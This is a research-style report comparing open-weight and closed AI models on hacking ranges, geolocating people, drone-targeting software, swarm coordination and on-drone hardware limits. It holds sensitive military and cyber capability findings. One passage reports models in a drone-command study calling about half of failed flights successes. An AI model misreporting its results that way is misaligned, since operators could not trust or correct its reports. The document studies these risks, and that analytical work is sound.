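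The long exercises take place on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with deliberate weaknesses. In one exercise, The Last Ones, a model starts with access to a corporate network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps in sequence. AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours. No one tells the model what to do when a step fails, so it has to notice the failure and change its plan.

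These exercises are the best public test of adaptive agency, since few others are as long, have such clear criteria for success and come from an evaluator with no model to sell. But they test hacking and the ability to follow a long plan together, so when a model stalls, AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for that step or lost track of the plan. Only losing track of the plan would carry over directly to an agent doing other work.

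Open models did worse on the long exercise than on the short tasks. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking even when it came out. From both kinds of test, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the long exercises weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

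Kimi K3 followed in July. UK AISI and CAISI ran it ten times on The Last Ones, and it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 finished the exercise once, while the two most reliable closed models had finished it in six and seven of their ten attempts.

Small differences in reliability at each step could produce a gap of that size. If all 32 steps were equally hard and failures were independent, a model that finishes one run in ten would succeed at each step about 93% of the time, and a model that finishes seven in ten would succeed about 99% of the time. The 93% model would complete only about 12 steps on average before its first failure. Kimi K3 reached step 17, so it probably handled the early steps more reliably than that and got stuck at particular later ones. Closing the gap would then mean improving the model at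 those steps, and making it more careful in general might not be enough.

ExploitBench, a test by Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It automatically awards marks for each stage of an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code they like, while the leading closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

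### The open models of autumn 2026

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company had trained it in controlled environments specifically to find software flaws. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on ExploitBench.

Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, which combines several tests, puts GLM-5.3 further back, at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months before (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Despite this lag, the model could exploit real software when Epoch tested it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the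 developers had published but not yet shipped to users.

Epoch AI and CAISI disagree about whether open models lag more in hacking or in general. On Epoch's general index, the best open models trailed by an average of four months from January 2026, less than GLM-5.3's lag in hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged less in hacking than in general. The two organisations used different tests and models, so neither result supports a general rule.

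Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest open model so far. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 trained with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of types of tasks. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

Moonshot also describes a long engineering task that resembles adaptation during development. Kimi K3.1 Pro worked on software to control a simulated human body. At first the body collapsed within seconds, but the model ran experiments, diagnosed the failures and revised the controller until the body walked for 11.2 seconds. When one way of improving the arm movements failed, the model investigated how the simulator behaved instead of trying the same thing again. An adaptive agent should work this way, but this is a single example that the company picked.

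AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new ranges with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026), published on 8 December, reports that the model performed about as well as Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June. The lag is four months if measured to Kimi K3.1 Pro's launch, or five if measured to the release of its weights. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) gives the scores. On a small corporate network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. With so few attempts, a difference of one success means little, so the results are evidence only of rough equality.

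Neither model completed the hardest range, Zero Energy, but *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both did.

The next table sets out how much the lag of a single model can vary with the test.

| Open model | Test | Closed models it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own selection | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
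| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, The Last Ones | None named; below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, general ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
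| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka, general index | Fable 5.1 | 2 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI, new long exercises | Mythos 5 | 4 to 5 months |

All three models lag further behind on the long exercises than on the most favourable test. A state relying on open models may be only two or three months behind if it wants a model to answer questions or write short programs, but it should expect to wait longer for an agent that can carry out a long plan without help.

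### Live opponents and military tasks

The simulated networks have no human defenders. In The Last Ones, a model also faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm, and the designers made sure a route to the end exists. A real defender could notice the intrusion, cut the connection and repair the weakness. These exercises therefore test whether a model can recover from its own mistakes, but not whether it can outwit someone who is responding to it.

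An attacker using a cheap model may make up for some of its unreliability by running it many times. AISI estimated that a full-length run of The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts on average has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. Against a live opponent, however, the first failure could give the attacker away and make the remaining attempts harder.

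AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests, and military work differs from hacking in ways that could widen or narrow the lag. A drone's camera may return a blurred image instead of the exact error message a computer usually gives. A drone in flight is also short of time, whereas the ranges limit how much text a model may process. Anthropic's targeting and drone experiments provide more direct evidence, and Kimi K3 trailed the best closed models in them.

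The published figures may also overstate the lag for a determined state. AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. CAISI tested the models in the form their developers released, but an army could fine-tune them for a single task, much as Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 for hacking. Fine-tuning helps only where the army can build a realistic training environment, and a computer network is easier to simulate than a battle.

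### Whether the lag will last

One explanation for the lag is that Chinese developers depend on distillation. The House committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the committees relied on hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories. The Decoder, a technology news site, used the same idea to explain why Kimi K3 was strong in general but weak at developing exploits. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking help, so a developer who collects Claude's answers for training would get few of that kind. If this is right, open models should stay furthest behind in the fields where closed models refuse to help, which include much military work.

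Kimi K3.1 Pro makes the explanation less convincing. Moonshot built it from Kimi K3 and attributes its gains to reinforcement learning, and within about three months it had matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges. Moonshot may also have had access to outputs from stronger closed models, so this evidence is not conclusive. But reinforcement learning in a simulated environment doesn't require outputs from another company's model. If this training produced the improvement, filters on closed models will do less to preserve the lag.

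Forecasts made in 2026 have assumed that open models would keep following closed ones. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available in six to twelve months. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro a little under six months later, and it performs about as well as a later version of Mythos, at least on AISI's ranges. AISI says the lag has "broadly held" since July. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027. If the lag stays between four and seven months, an open model should complete Zero Energy in the first half of 2027, though closed models will probably have improved again by then.

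## Experiments on targeting, drone software and coordination

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published its tests of how well AI models can locate people and write drone software. It compared four of its own closed models (Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and the less capable Sonnet 5) with Kimi K3, and also ran one test on GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models at locating people from what they had written, but was far behind at writing software that would let a drone hit a vehicle.

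### Finding people from posts and photographs

In an intelligence agency, a targeter identifies people of interest and then locates them. Anthropic tested how well a model could identify people, using simulated posts from several social media platforms. The model had to decide which accounts belonged to the same person, and then whether each person was a target, a close associate of a target or a bystander. The test had 200 tasks, of which 68 were easy, 68 medium and 64 hard.

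Anthropic scored the answers with a measure called F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of the model's answers that are right) and recall *R* (the share of the right answers that it finds):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A cautious model that links only the most obvious accounts, with a precision of 90% and a recall of 30%, scores just 0.45. Mythos Preview did best at linking accounts and classifying people. Kimi K3 linked accounts about as well as the best closed models on the easy and medium tasks but fell behind on the hard ones, where the evidence was noisier and people covered their tracks better. The hard tasks are the most relevant to war because soldiers and spies have good reason to cover their tracks.

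A language model wrote the posts, and their phrasing is repetitive and unnatural. Anthropic therefore uses the scores to compare models, not to measure how well they would do on real accounts. The time saved is easier to interpret. An analyst would need two and a half hours just to read the roughly 37,000 words in a typical task, while Mythos Preview produced a full assessment in 11 minutes on average.

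Anthropic tested the second job, locating people, on real data. It gave the models photographs from Flickr, but no location data or search tools. Across 6,000 photographs, Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 km, so half of its guesses were closer than that. The median error was 181 km for Opus 5, 384 km for Sonnet 5 and 385 km for Kimi K3.

The human baseline came from GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a Street View image was taken. In 458 duels, the median error was 151 km for players in the Champion Division, the top 0.01%, and 1,714 km for those in the Gold Division. Kimi K3 would fall between them. The comparison is rough, because the players saw different images and could look and move around, while the models had one still photograph. But the models' photographs may have been easier to place, because people often photograph famous places, which are easier to recognise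 than an ordinary stretch of road.

Kimi K3 was better at locating the photographs than its median error suggests. It placed 16.7% of them within 1 km of the correct location, close to Opus 5's 18.0% and well above Sonnet 5's 9.9%. For finding a particular person, these close guesses matter more than the typical error.

In a test using text, Anthropic gave the models a week of posts from each of 1,697 users in a 2010 collection of tweets and asked them to work out where the users lived. The models could also use a restricted search tool. Mythos Preview had a median error of 20.1 km, compared with 26.4 km for Kimi K3, 31.0 km for GLM-5.2 and 31.3 km for Sonnet 5. Guessing New York every time gave an error of 727 km. To check whether the models had memorised this public data, Anthropic gave them only the pseudonyms of 185 users, without their posts, and no model could locate any of them.

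An error of 20 or 26 km is small enough to identify a metropolitan area but too large to identify a home. At least one of the six models reliably placed 135 users, or 8%, within 1 km. Of these, 95 had revealed their location by naming a street, a venue or a university hall, and 17 through such things as dialect and local events. Anthropic attributes the other 23 mostly to luck.

The test may also have understated the differences between the models. Its rules blocked any search that quoted a user's post, and Anthropic suspects that unrestricted searching would improve the results and perhaps widen those differences. None of these tests required a model to locate a unit on a battlefield in near real time.

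### Writing software for simulated drones

Models wrote and revised flight software for three tasks, the hardest of which was steering a drone into a vehicle that Anthropic had marked in the first camera image. Each model had five trials of 12 launches in each of nine settings, or 540 launches in total. Opus 5's software hit the vehicle on 20% of launches, Mythos Preview's on 13%, Mythos 5's on 10%, Kimi K3's on 1.6% and Sonnet 5's on 0.7%.

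Nearly all of Kimi K3's hits came in the easiest setting, against a conspicuous parked vehicle. It hit on nine of the 60 launches in that setting (15%), and its overall hit rate of 1.6% across 540 launches also works out to about nine hits. Opus 5 hit on 80% of launches in that setting and 47% when the vehicle moved at road speed. No model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, took evasive action or stood among decoys.

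The effective sample is smaller than 540 launches. The 12 launches in each trial all used versions of one program, so one bad design could spoil most of them. Each model had, in effect, five attempts at writing the software for each setting. The gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is too large for this to matter much, but the gap between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 could be due to chance.

Kimi K3 did better at the second task, dropping a payload on a target. Against a stationary target, its median miss was under five metres on 83% of flights, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5 achieved this on almost every flight. Against a slowly moving target, Kimi K3 succeeded on 53% of flights and Mythos Preview on 77%. When Anthropic added gusts of wind and a weaving target, only Opus 5 succeeded with any regularity, on 28% of flights.

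The third task was to fly a route. Kimi K3's software reached the destination when satellite navigation worked. In all four settings with lost or false signals, it kept relying on the signal and ended up more than 100 metres away. Opus 5's software typically ended 15 to 20 metres away when the signal disappeared, and about a third of its flights came within five metres. Every model's software failed when the signal was falsified slowly and subtly. Jamming is routine in Ukraine, so failing to navigate without a reliable signal would matter more to an army than missing a few targets in clear weather.

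| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, median error | 37 km | 181 km | 384 km | 385 km |
| Photographs placed within 1 km | 23.7% | 18.0% | 9.9% | 16.7% |
| Text, median error | 20.1 km | 21.7 km | 31.3 km | 26.4 km |
| Hits on a parked, conspicuous vehicle | 70% | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Hits across all nine settings | 13% | 20% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Payload within 5 m, stationary target | 92% | Nearly 100% | 92% | 83% |
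| Payload within 5 m, slowly moving target | 77% | 76% | Under 50% | 53% |

The ranking of the closed models also changes from row to row. Mythos Preview was far better than Opus 5 at working out where photographs were taken, which Anthropic attributes to better vision and knowledge of the world, but worse at hitting vehicles. A general index of ability would not have predicted either result. Work on drone software requires a model to diagnose a failure and try again. Open models also lagged furthest in the hacking exercises that required this.

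### Whether the scores are a floor

Anthropic argues that the drone scores are "a floor rather than a ceiling". The models worked alone, with no internet access, no finished software to build on and no engineer to study the flight records. A state would have all three, and it could fine-tune an open model for the task. A competent team using Kimi K3 could almost certainly build a system that hits its target more than 1.6% of the time. Moonshot has also released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, since the tests.

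An engineer who can find Kimi K3's mistakes might be able to write the software without it, or buy part of it, so success with the model would not show that the model was responsible. Anthropic notes that some drones in service have a dedicated target-tracking module, which would remove the main cause of failure in the harder settings. Measuring what a model adds would require comparing a group of engineers who use it with a similar group who have only existing tools. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not measure this uplift directly.

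Performance in real flight could also be lower than these scores. The simulated images were much simpler than real ones, which made the task easier in some ways. It was harder in other ways, because real drones can carry better cameras and camouflage is easier to achieve in a simulation. Anthropic relies on the cases of misuse in its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* as evidence that the threat is real, and uses the simulations to show where abilities are heading.

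A separate experiment, Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, included a real drone. Andon Labs divided the job of finding and following a person in an office into five parts: mapping the office, locating the drone on the map, flying between rooms, detecting the person and following them. It compared 15 closed models with software that its staff had written with the help of coding agents. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched that software at least once in ten simulated runs on four of the five parts, but its average run matched it on only three. Across the models, average performance trailed the best runs by about six months.

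On the real drone, Fable 5 detected and followed a person better than the baseline software. However, errors in its map led to errors in navigation, and it flew the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. Mapping was also the part it had failed in simulation. This is some reason to trust simulated results, though the drone moved slowly and Andon Labs tested it in only one office.

Anthropic sells closed models and argues in the same post for protecting democracies' advantage in chips. It also designed, ran and scored the tests itself. Those interests might lead it to exaggerate what open models can do, but it reported that Kimi K3 hardly ever hit the vehicle and that its own Opus 5 did so most often. Its interests are more apparent in its conclusion that open models are "close enough behind that the gap should not be mistaken for safety". The results on locating people support that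 conclusion, but for guiding a drone to a vehicle, it depends on a forecast that open models will catch up.

### Coordination in larger groups

Anthropic tested one model with one drone at a time. Academic researchers have studied groups of agents, mostly in simulations much simpler than Anthropic's.

Ruan and colleagues saw agents form isolated clusters and block one another in SwarmBench, a grid world where each agent could see only the 5-by-5 area around it and send short messages to agents nearby. The five tasks included surrounding a moving prey, carrying food to a nest and pushing a heavy obstacle out of an exit. Five of the 13 models were open. The best of these, DeepSeek-V3, had a total score of 17.2, compared with 27.4 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. DeepSeek-R1, which its developer had trained to reason at length, scored only 10.0, but it was one of just two models that ever moved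 the obstacle.

Sixteen agents were better than eight at pushing a simpler obstacle, a task that needed force, but larger groups collected less food because the agents got in each other's way. Messages often changed what an agent did next, but their content was only weakly related to the group's success. The agents seemed to coordinate mostly by watching one another.

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger teams of three open models, DeepSeek-V3.1, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Next. It divided a set of data among 2 to 100 agents, which had to exchange messages and agree on an answer, such as the largest number or a sorted list. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three, succeeded 61% of the time in pairs and 18% in teams of 100. When the task required information to pass between all the agents, its teams of 50 or more never succeeded.

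Larger teams also had more data to process, so Liu and colleagues gave one agent all the data as a comparison. On the tasks with the most communication, a single copy of gpt-oss-120b processed ten agents' worth of data correctly 60% of the time, while a team of ten succeeded 9% of the time. The agents in a team often had most of the information they needed, but some answered before they had heard from enough of the others, some never agreed, and some made mistakes when they combined the data. The researchers generated the correct answers with short conventional programs, which make none of these mistakes.

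Training can reduce the problem. In *Waggle*, Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to control every member of a group, choosing each member's actions using only what that member could observe. They tested it on versions of both benchmarks and compared it with agents that did not communicate and agents that followed a hand-written rule. The table gives the percentage of Silo-Bench tasks that each type of agent completed.

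| Number of agents | Trained model | Hand-written rule | No communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 86.3 | 77.6 | 10.7 |
| 32 | 79.0 | 69.7 | 9.8 |
| 64 | 58.2 | 15.0 | 11.7 |

For small groups, the rule worked almost as well as the trained model. The trained model did much better only with 64 agents, and a better rule might have narrowed that gap. The trained model also depended on conventional software that carried messages, discarded old ones and flagged contradictions. When Zou and colleagues removed the part that handled contradictions, groups no longer recovered from mistaken conclusions.

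Even so, this is the best evidence that open weights could help with coordination, because a state can only use this method if it can train the model. The training also helped Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. But the training examples came from GPT-4o, a closed model, so distillation contributed to the improvement too.

### Coordination over poor links

When agents cannot communicate, each has to guess what the others will do. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) distinguishes games in which players must all choose the same action from games in which they must take different roles. Identical copies of a model, given the same information, will tend to make the same choice. That helps if they need to meet at the same place but not if each has to go somewhere different.

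*Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) presents a way to use this tendency. Two to six simulated robots each had to reach a different goal on a map they could all see. They exchanged their preferences once. If two robots wanted the same goal, each separately named the robot that should have it, and if their answers matched, they could go to different goals. The researchers tested seven open models, all small enough to run on a local computer, on 100 maps, five times each.

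Copies of Google's Gemma 4 12B agreed on the first attempt in 99.0% of conflicts. The rate was 96.6% for the smaller Gemma 4 E4B and 60.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, an older model. Robots using either Gemma model took about 13.8 steps on average to finish, compared with 13.2 for the best possible assignment and 16.1 for a simple method that sent robots to their nearest goals. Robots using either of the two Llama models took longer than those using the simple method.

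The Gemma results show that small open models have improved, but they are not strong evidence for using a language model for this task. Every robot had the same map and table of distances, so each could have run the same conventional algorithm, with a fixed rule for ties. They would all have reached the same best assignment without exchanging messages. A language model would be more useful if the robots had different or incomplete information, which this experiment did not test.

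*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) tested language models under harder conditions. In its simulation, four defenders protected an area from two or four intruders, and language models made the decisions on both sides. The defenders saw only part of the arena and shared reports over links that could fail. All the models were closed, but the study is useful because it separates the effect of the model from the effect of how the team was organised.

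One team had a central commander. In another, each defender chose its own task. In the third, defenders also chose their own tasks but settled conflicts through an auction, a conventional algorithm that gives each task to the highest bidder. When all three teams used the same inexpensive model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, intruders got through in 32% of episodes against the team with a commander, 29% against the independent defenders and 15% against the team with the auction.

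Short radio range raised the commander's failure rate by 18 percentage points and left the auction team's almost unchanged. False reports from a compromised defender and bursts of lost messages also seemed to hurt the commander more, but those differences could be due to chance. Defenders in the auction team did, however, duplicate each other's work in 27% of checks under short radio range, compared with almost none when their links were good.

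Two features of the study limit what it shows about real drones. The simulation paused while the models answered, which took a median of 2.0 seconds for the inexpensive model and 5.7 seconds for a stronger one. All three teams also used language models, so the comparison does not show how well the auction would have worked with bids from a fixed formula.

### What a better model adds

Anthropic's tests on locating people and writing drone software support the third premise, that better models supply missing abilities. Stronger models generally did better in these tests, and the strongest sometimes succeeded when the others failed completely. For coordination, how much a better model helps depends on how much the system leaves it to decide.

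Ullah and colleagues tested two levels of freedom in the auction team. They first let each model choose only among prepared options, then let it reset the priorities behind its bids and ignore intruders. With more freedom, the inexpensive model let intruders through in 23 of 30 episodes and the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol in 7 of 30. But the stronger model with more freedom did no better than the inexpensive model with less, because good rules had made up for the weaker model.

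The stronger model was more useful when the information was false. As commander, it let intruders through in 4 of 60 episodes with false reports, compared with 22 for the inexpensive model. But when the researchers showed the models pictures of intruders disguised as birds, even the stronger model ignored the intruders in about 60% of its decisions. A one-sentence warning, which a person had to supply, reduced that to 25% when it acted as commander and to zero in the auction team, while the inexpensive model still made many mistakes.

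General ability can also be a poor guide to cooperation. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) compared eight models, including the open DeepSeek-R1, in teams of ten identical agents. A model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, explained only 2.5% of the variation in how much work its team completed. A comparison of eight models could easily miss a moderate relationship, so this is weak evidence that ability does not matter, but it is better evidence that a state should not choose a model for a swarm by its general ranking.

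Two other studies had models turn an operator's order into a drone mission. In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), a model used a single instruction in ordinary language to start a reconnaissance mission by several drones, partly by generating code. Across 255 missions run with three different models, simulated drones found the incident 95.7% of the time. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo and Gigli, 2026) tested six models on four simulated missions and found them unreliable even at simple tasks without software to connect them to the drones and carry out their commands.

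In the classical flocking program in *LLM-Powered Swarms* (2025), each simulated bird follows three simple rules without a language model. If better models help mainly by writing such programs before a mission, the third premise becomes more plausible, because the strongest closed models are already good at that kind of work. Kimi K3's poor results in the drone tests would also matter more, because they came from the same cycle of writing, testing and revising programs. None of these experiments put a current open model in charge of several physical drones while an opponent jammed their links.

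## Forecasts of when capable models will fit on drones

In November 2026, GovAI forecast that it would be at least one to three years before most drones could carry a model as capable as today's best. A drone with such a model might be able to replan after an enemy jammed its link to headquarters. The forecast only covers when the model will fit, and it could take longer for the model to fly the drone well or for an army to adopt it.

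### A distant model or one on board

A drone can send its camera footage to a large model in a data centre or a nearby vehicle, or it can run a smaller model on board. The large model is more capable, but an enemy can jam the link. *Onboard AI* (Miller and Lohn, 2023) describes other dangers of relying on a remote model. An enemy may intercept or alter the signals, or use them to locate the soldiers sending them. If many drones rely on one mobile computer, destroying it cuts them all off from the model.

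American military planners increasingly expect to lose their communications links. *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’* (Harper, 2026) quotes General Dan Caine's warning that US formations will be "jammed across the spectrum". *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) advises the US military to assume that connectivity will be poor or nonexistent in most future operations.

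Steckler (2026) notes in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment study, that a growing number of drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, which makes them immune to radio jamming. The same cable could in principle connect a drone to a large model, but only as far as the cable reaches.

GovAI expects armies to combine the two approaches. The most sophisticated autonomy would first run on computers off the drone and on small numbers of large, expensive aircraft, while cheap mass-produced drones would carry more limited models.

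### Memory, power, weight and response time

A computer normally has to hold all of a model's parameters in working memory while the model runs. The memory needed, in gigabytes, is the number of parameters in billions times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, so at 16 bits each it needs about 1,490 GB. Engineers can reduce this to 372 GB by rounding each parameter to 4 bits, though this usually makes the model somewhat worse.

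Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor, a current high-end computer for robots, has 128 GB of memory, according to Newegg's retail listing, *NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit*. Even the 4-bit version of GLM-5.2 takes up almost three times that much, and the computer also needs memory for images, text and other software.

More powerful computers also use more electricity and weigh more. Suppose a small drone needs 200 watts to fly and has a battery that lasts 30 minutes. A computer drawing another 50 watts would cut the flight to 24 minutes, and the computer's weight would shorten it further. Miller and Lohn note that a chip's packaging can make it ten times heavier.

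Miller and Lohn illustrated how shrinking a model affects its performance with YOLOv7, a family of narrow models that find objects in images. The largest version scored about 57% on a standard measure of precision but needed a computer that was too big and used too much power for a small drone. The smallest, at one twenty-fifth of the size, could run on a small drone but scored 38.7%. Steckler reports a similar loss for the best detectors now available, which perform roughly 30% worse on small devices than in the laboratory. The loss depends on the task, however. Miller and Lohn found that Google's translation models for phones performed about as well as those in its data centres.

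Response time is a separate limit. If a model takes two seconds to answer, a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 40 metres in that time, so it could hit an obstacle 30 metres ahead before the answer arrives.

A language model writes in fragments of words, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each fragment, so larger models tend to answer more slowly. The Thor can read 273 GB a second. If it has to read 32 GB of weights each time, it can produce at most about 8.5 fragments a second. A reply of 17 fragments, or roughly a dozen words, then takes at least about two seconds. Some models use only part of their weights for each fragment, which makes them faster but does not reduce the memory they need.

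A model can fit on a drone and still be too slow to navigate it. *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models with 8 billion and 11 billion parameters as navigators for a simulated drone. At 4 bits per parameter, the larger model's weights would take up only 5.5 GB. Both models produced continuous routes with unlimited computing power in the cloud, but on hardware like a drone's, delays left the drone hovering in place and drifting. A fast conventional controller kept it stable, so the delays were a greater risk to the mission than to basic control of the aircraft.

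Moving a model to a drone's computer can also cause problems that can't be predicted from the model's size. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) tested four small open-weight models that make decisions instead of writing text. On a Mac, the best one correctly answered 77.65% of a set of questions about drone missions. On a drone's computer, three of the four never answered a question, each for a different reason. In a separate comparison, the same model file ran 12 to 17 times slower on the drone's computer than on the Mac and gave some different answers.

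### What GovAI forecast

GovAI assessed what general-purpose models can currently do on drones and estimated when a model as capable as today's frontier models would be small enough to fit in a drone's memory. The estimate assumes that drone hardware keeps its current limits and that models of a given ability keep shrinking at the recent rate. On those assumptions, such a model would fit on most drones between late 2027 and late 2029 at the earliest.

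A simpler calculation shows how much depends on the rate at which models shrink. Suppose the size of model needed to match GLM-5.2 halves every six months. The wait until it fits into *M* gigabytes of memory is then

months = 6 × log₂(372 / *M*).

The table applies this to four memory sizes found in existing or planned Jetson products. It assumes the 4-bit weights can use all of the memory, which is generous.

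| Memory | Largest model at 4 bits | Wait for a model as capable as GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 GB | 256 billion parameters | 9 months |
| 32 GB | 64 billion parameters | 21 months |
| 16 GB | 32 billion parameters | 27 months |
| 8 GB | 16 billion parameters | 33 months |

Doubling a drone's memory shortens the wait by only six months, because it replaces one halving of the model's size. If models took a year to halve in size instead of six months, every wait in the table would double. The date therefore depends more on how fast models shrink than on whether drones get somewhat better chips. GLM-5.2 is weaker than today's best closed models, so fitting a model as capable as those on a drone would probably take longer.

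GovAI's forecast covers both open and closed models, but a state that depends on open weights can use only the open ones. If small open models trail small closed ones by four to seven months, as large open models do in tests, that state would have to wait that much longer.

A model that fits on a drone might still fly it worse than a person would. GovAI found that general-purpose AI does not yet match human drone operators. Small, narrow models respond quickly but can't handle many complex battlefield decisions. Large models can weigh the context of a decision, but they have not proved reliable in changing conditions and are too slow for many tasks.

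Flight tests support the concern about reliability. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (January 2026) tested how well 22 open and closed models could command drones in more than 1,000 simulated flights and 27 real ones. The models reported about half of the failed flights as successes. They also could not keep track of time, so the researchers concluded that other software should handle timing and decide when a mission is complete. Newer models may do better, but false reports would be especially dangerous on a jammed drone, because headquarters could not check them until the link returned.

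Given these doubts, GovAI advises the Pentagon to train large numbers of drone pilots for the foreseeable future while developing tests of whether autonomous systems meet human standards in harsh conditions. It also recommends experimenting with different kinds of models and sharing good data with developers.

### The market for drone chips

Nvidia leads this market with its Jetson chips, which Russia gets through grey-market suppliers despite export controls, according to Steckler. GovAI warns that America's advantage may not last, because competitors advertise lower prices, better efficiency or more computing power. An army would want the chip that performs best within its drone's weight and power limits, and that may not be the fastest chip.

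Nvidia is making smaller computers for this kind of use. The Chinese technology news site 智东西 reports in *英伟达推出全新Jetson Thor计算机* (2026) that the company plans to sell two new modules in early 2027. The T3000 will have 32 GB of memory and about half the size and power consumption of the existing T5000, and the T2000 will have 16 GB. Electronic Design's *Mini SOM Brings LLMs to Robots and Drones* (2026) describes another new module, the Jetson Orin Nano 2, which has more computing power and reads memory faster than its predecessor.

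Demand for compact AI hardware is mostly commercial. *Nvidia unveils Thor-based modules for robots and edge AI* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes the Thor modules to demand from businesses for compact hardware that can run advanced models without the cloud. In *What Are the Best Platforms for Running Open-Source AI Models on Drones*, Nvidia also promotes Jetson for running open-weight models on drones. Armies can therefore benefit from chips that companies develop for factories and delivery robots.

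The United States leads in only some of the chips that drones use. Steckler points out that drones also use a larger number of simpler chips for flight control, communications and sensors, and that China is on track to control the global market for those.

### Chinese models and American developers

GovAI argues that US forces may have to choose between putting Chinese open-weight models on their drones and using American models that could be worse. American companies restrict their best models and do not prioritise making them efficient outside data centres. Open-weight models avoid many of these problems, but the best ones are Chinese. The House Homeland Security Committee, reporting with a second committee, similarly found that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative that competes on price and performance.

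The argument is stronger for large models than for those that fit on a drone now. Kimi K3 is far too large for a small drone, so China's advantage would have to come from engineers compressing such models or using them to train smaller ones. American companies also publish good small models, such as Google's Gemma 4.

Whether American AI companies will cooperate with the military is already a political fight. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) recounts that in February the Trump administration barred Anthropic from federal contracts after the company refused to loosen its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. By late October, it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Anthropic's models, but other AI companies had signed agreements that appear to give the military more control. The shortage GovAI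 fears depends partly on company policy, which can change faster than the hardware.

GovAI recommends that American developers consider giving vetted defence firms access to their best coding tools with fewer safeguards, and selling models designed for limited hardware to the military. It also says they should watch for adversaries using coding agents to develop drones, and consider what to withhold given the risk of distillation. Elbaum (2026) warns in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that adversaries could distil the publicly released models on which the Pentagon's systems are based.

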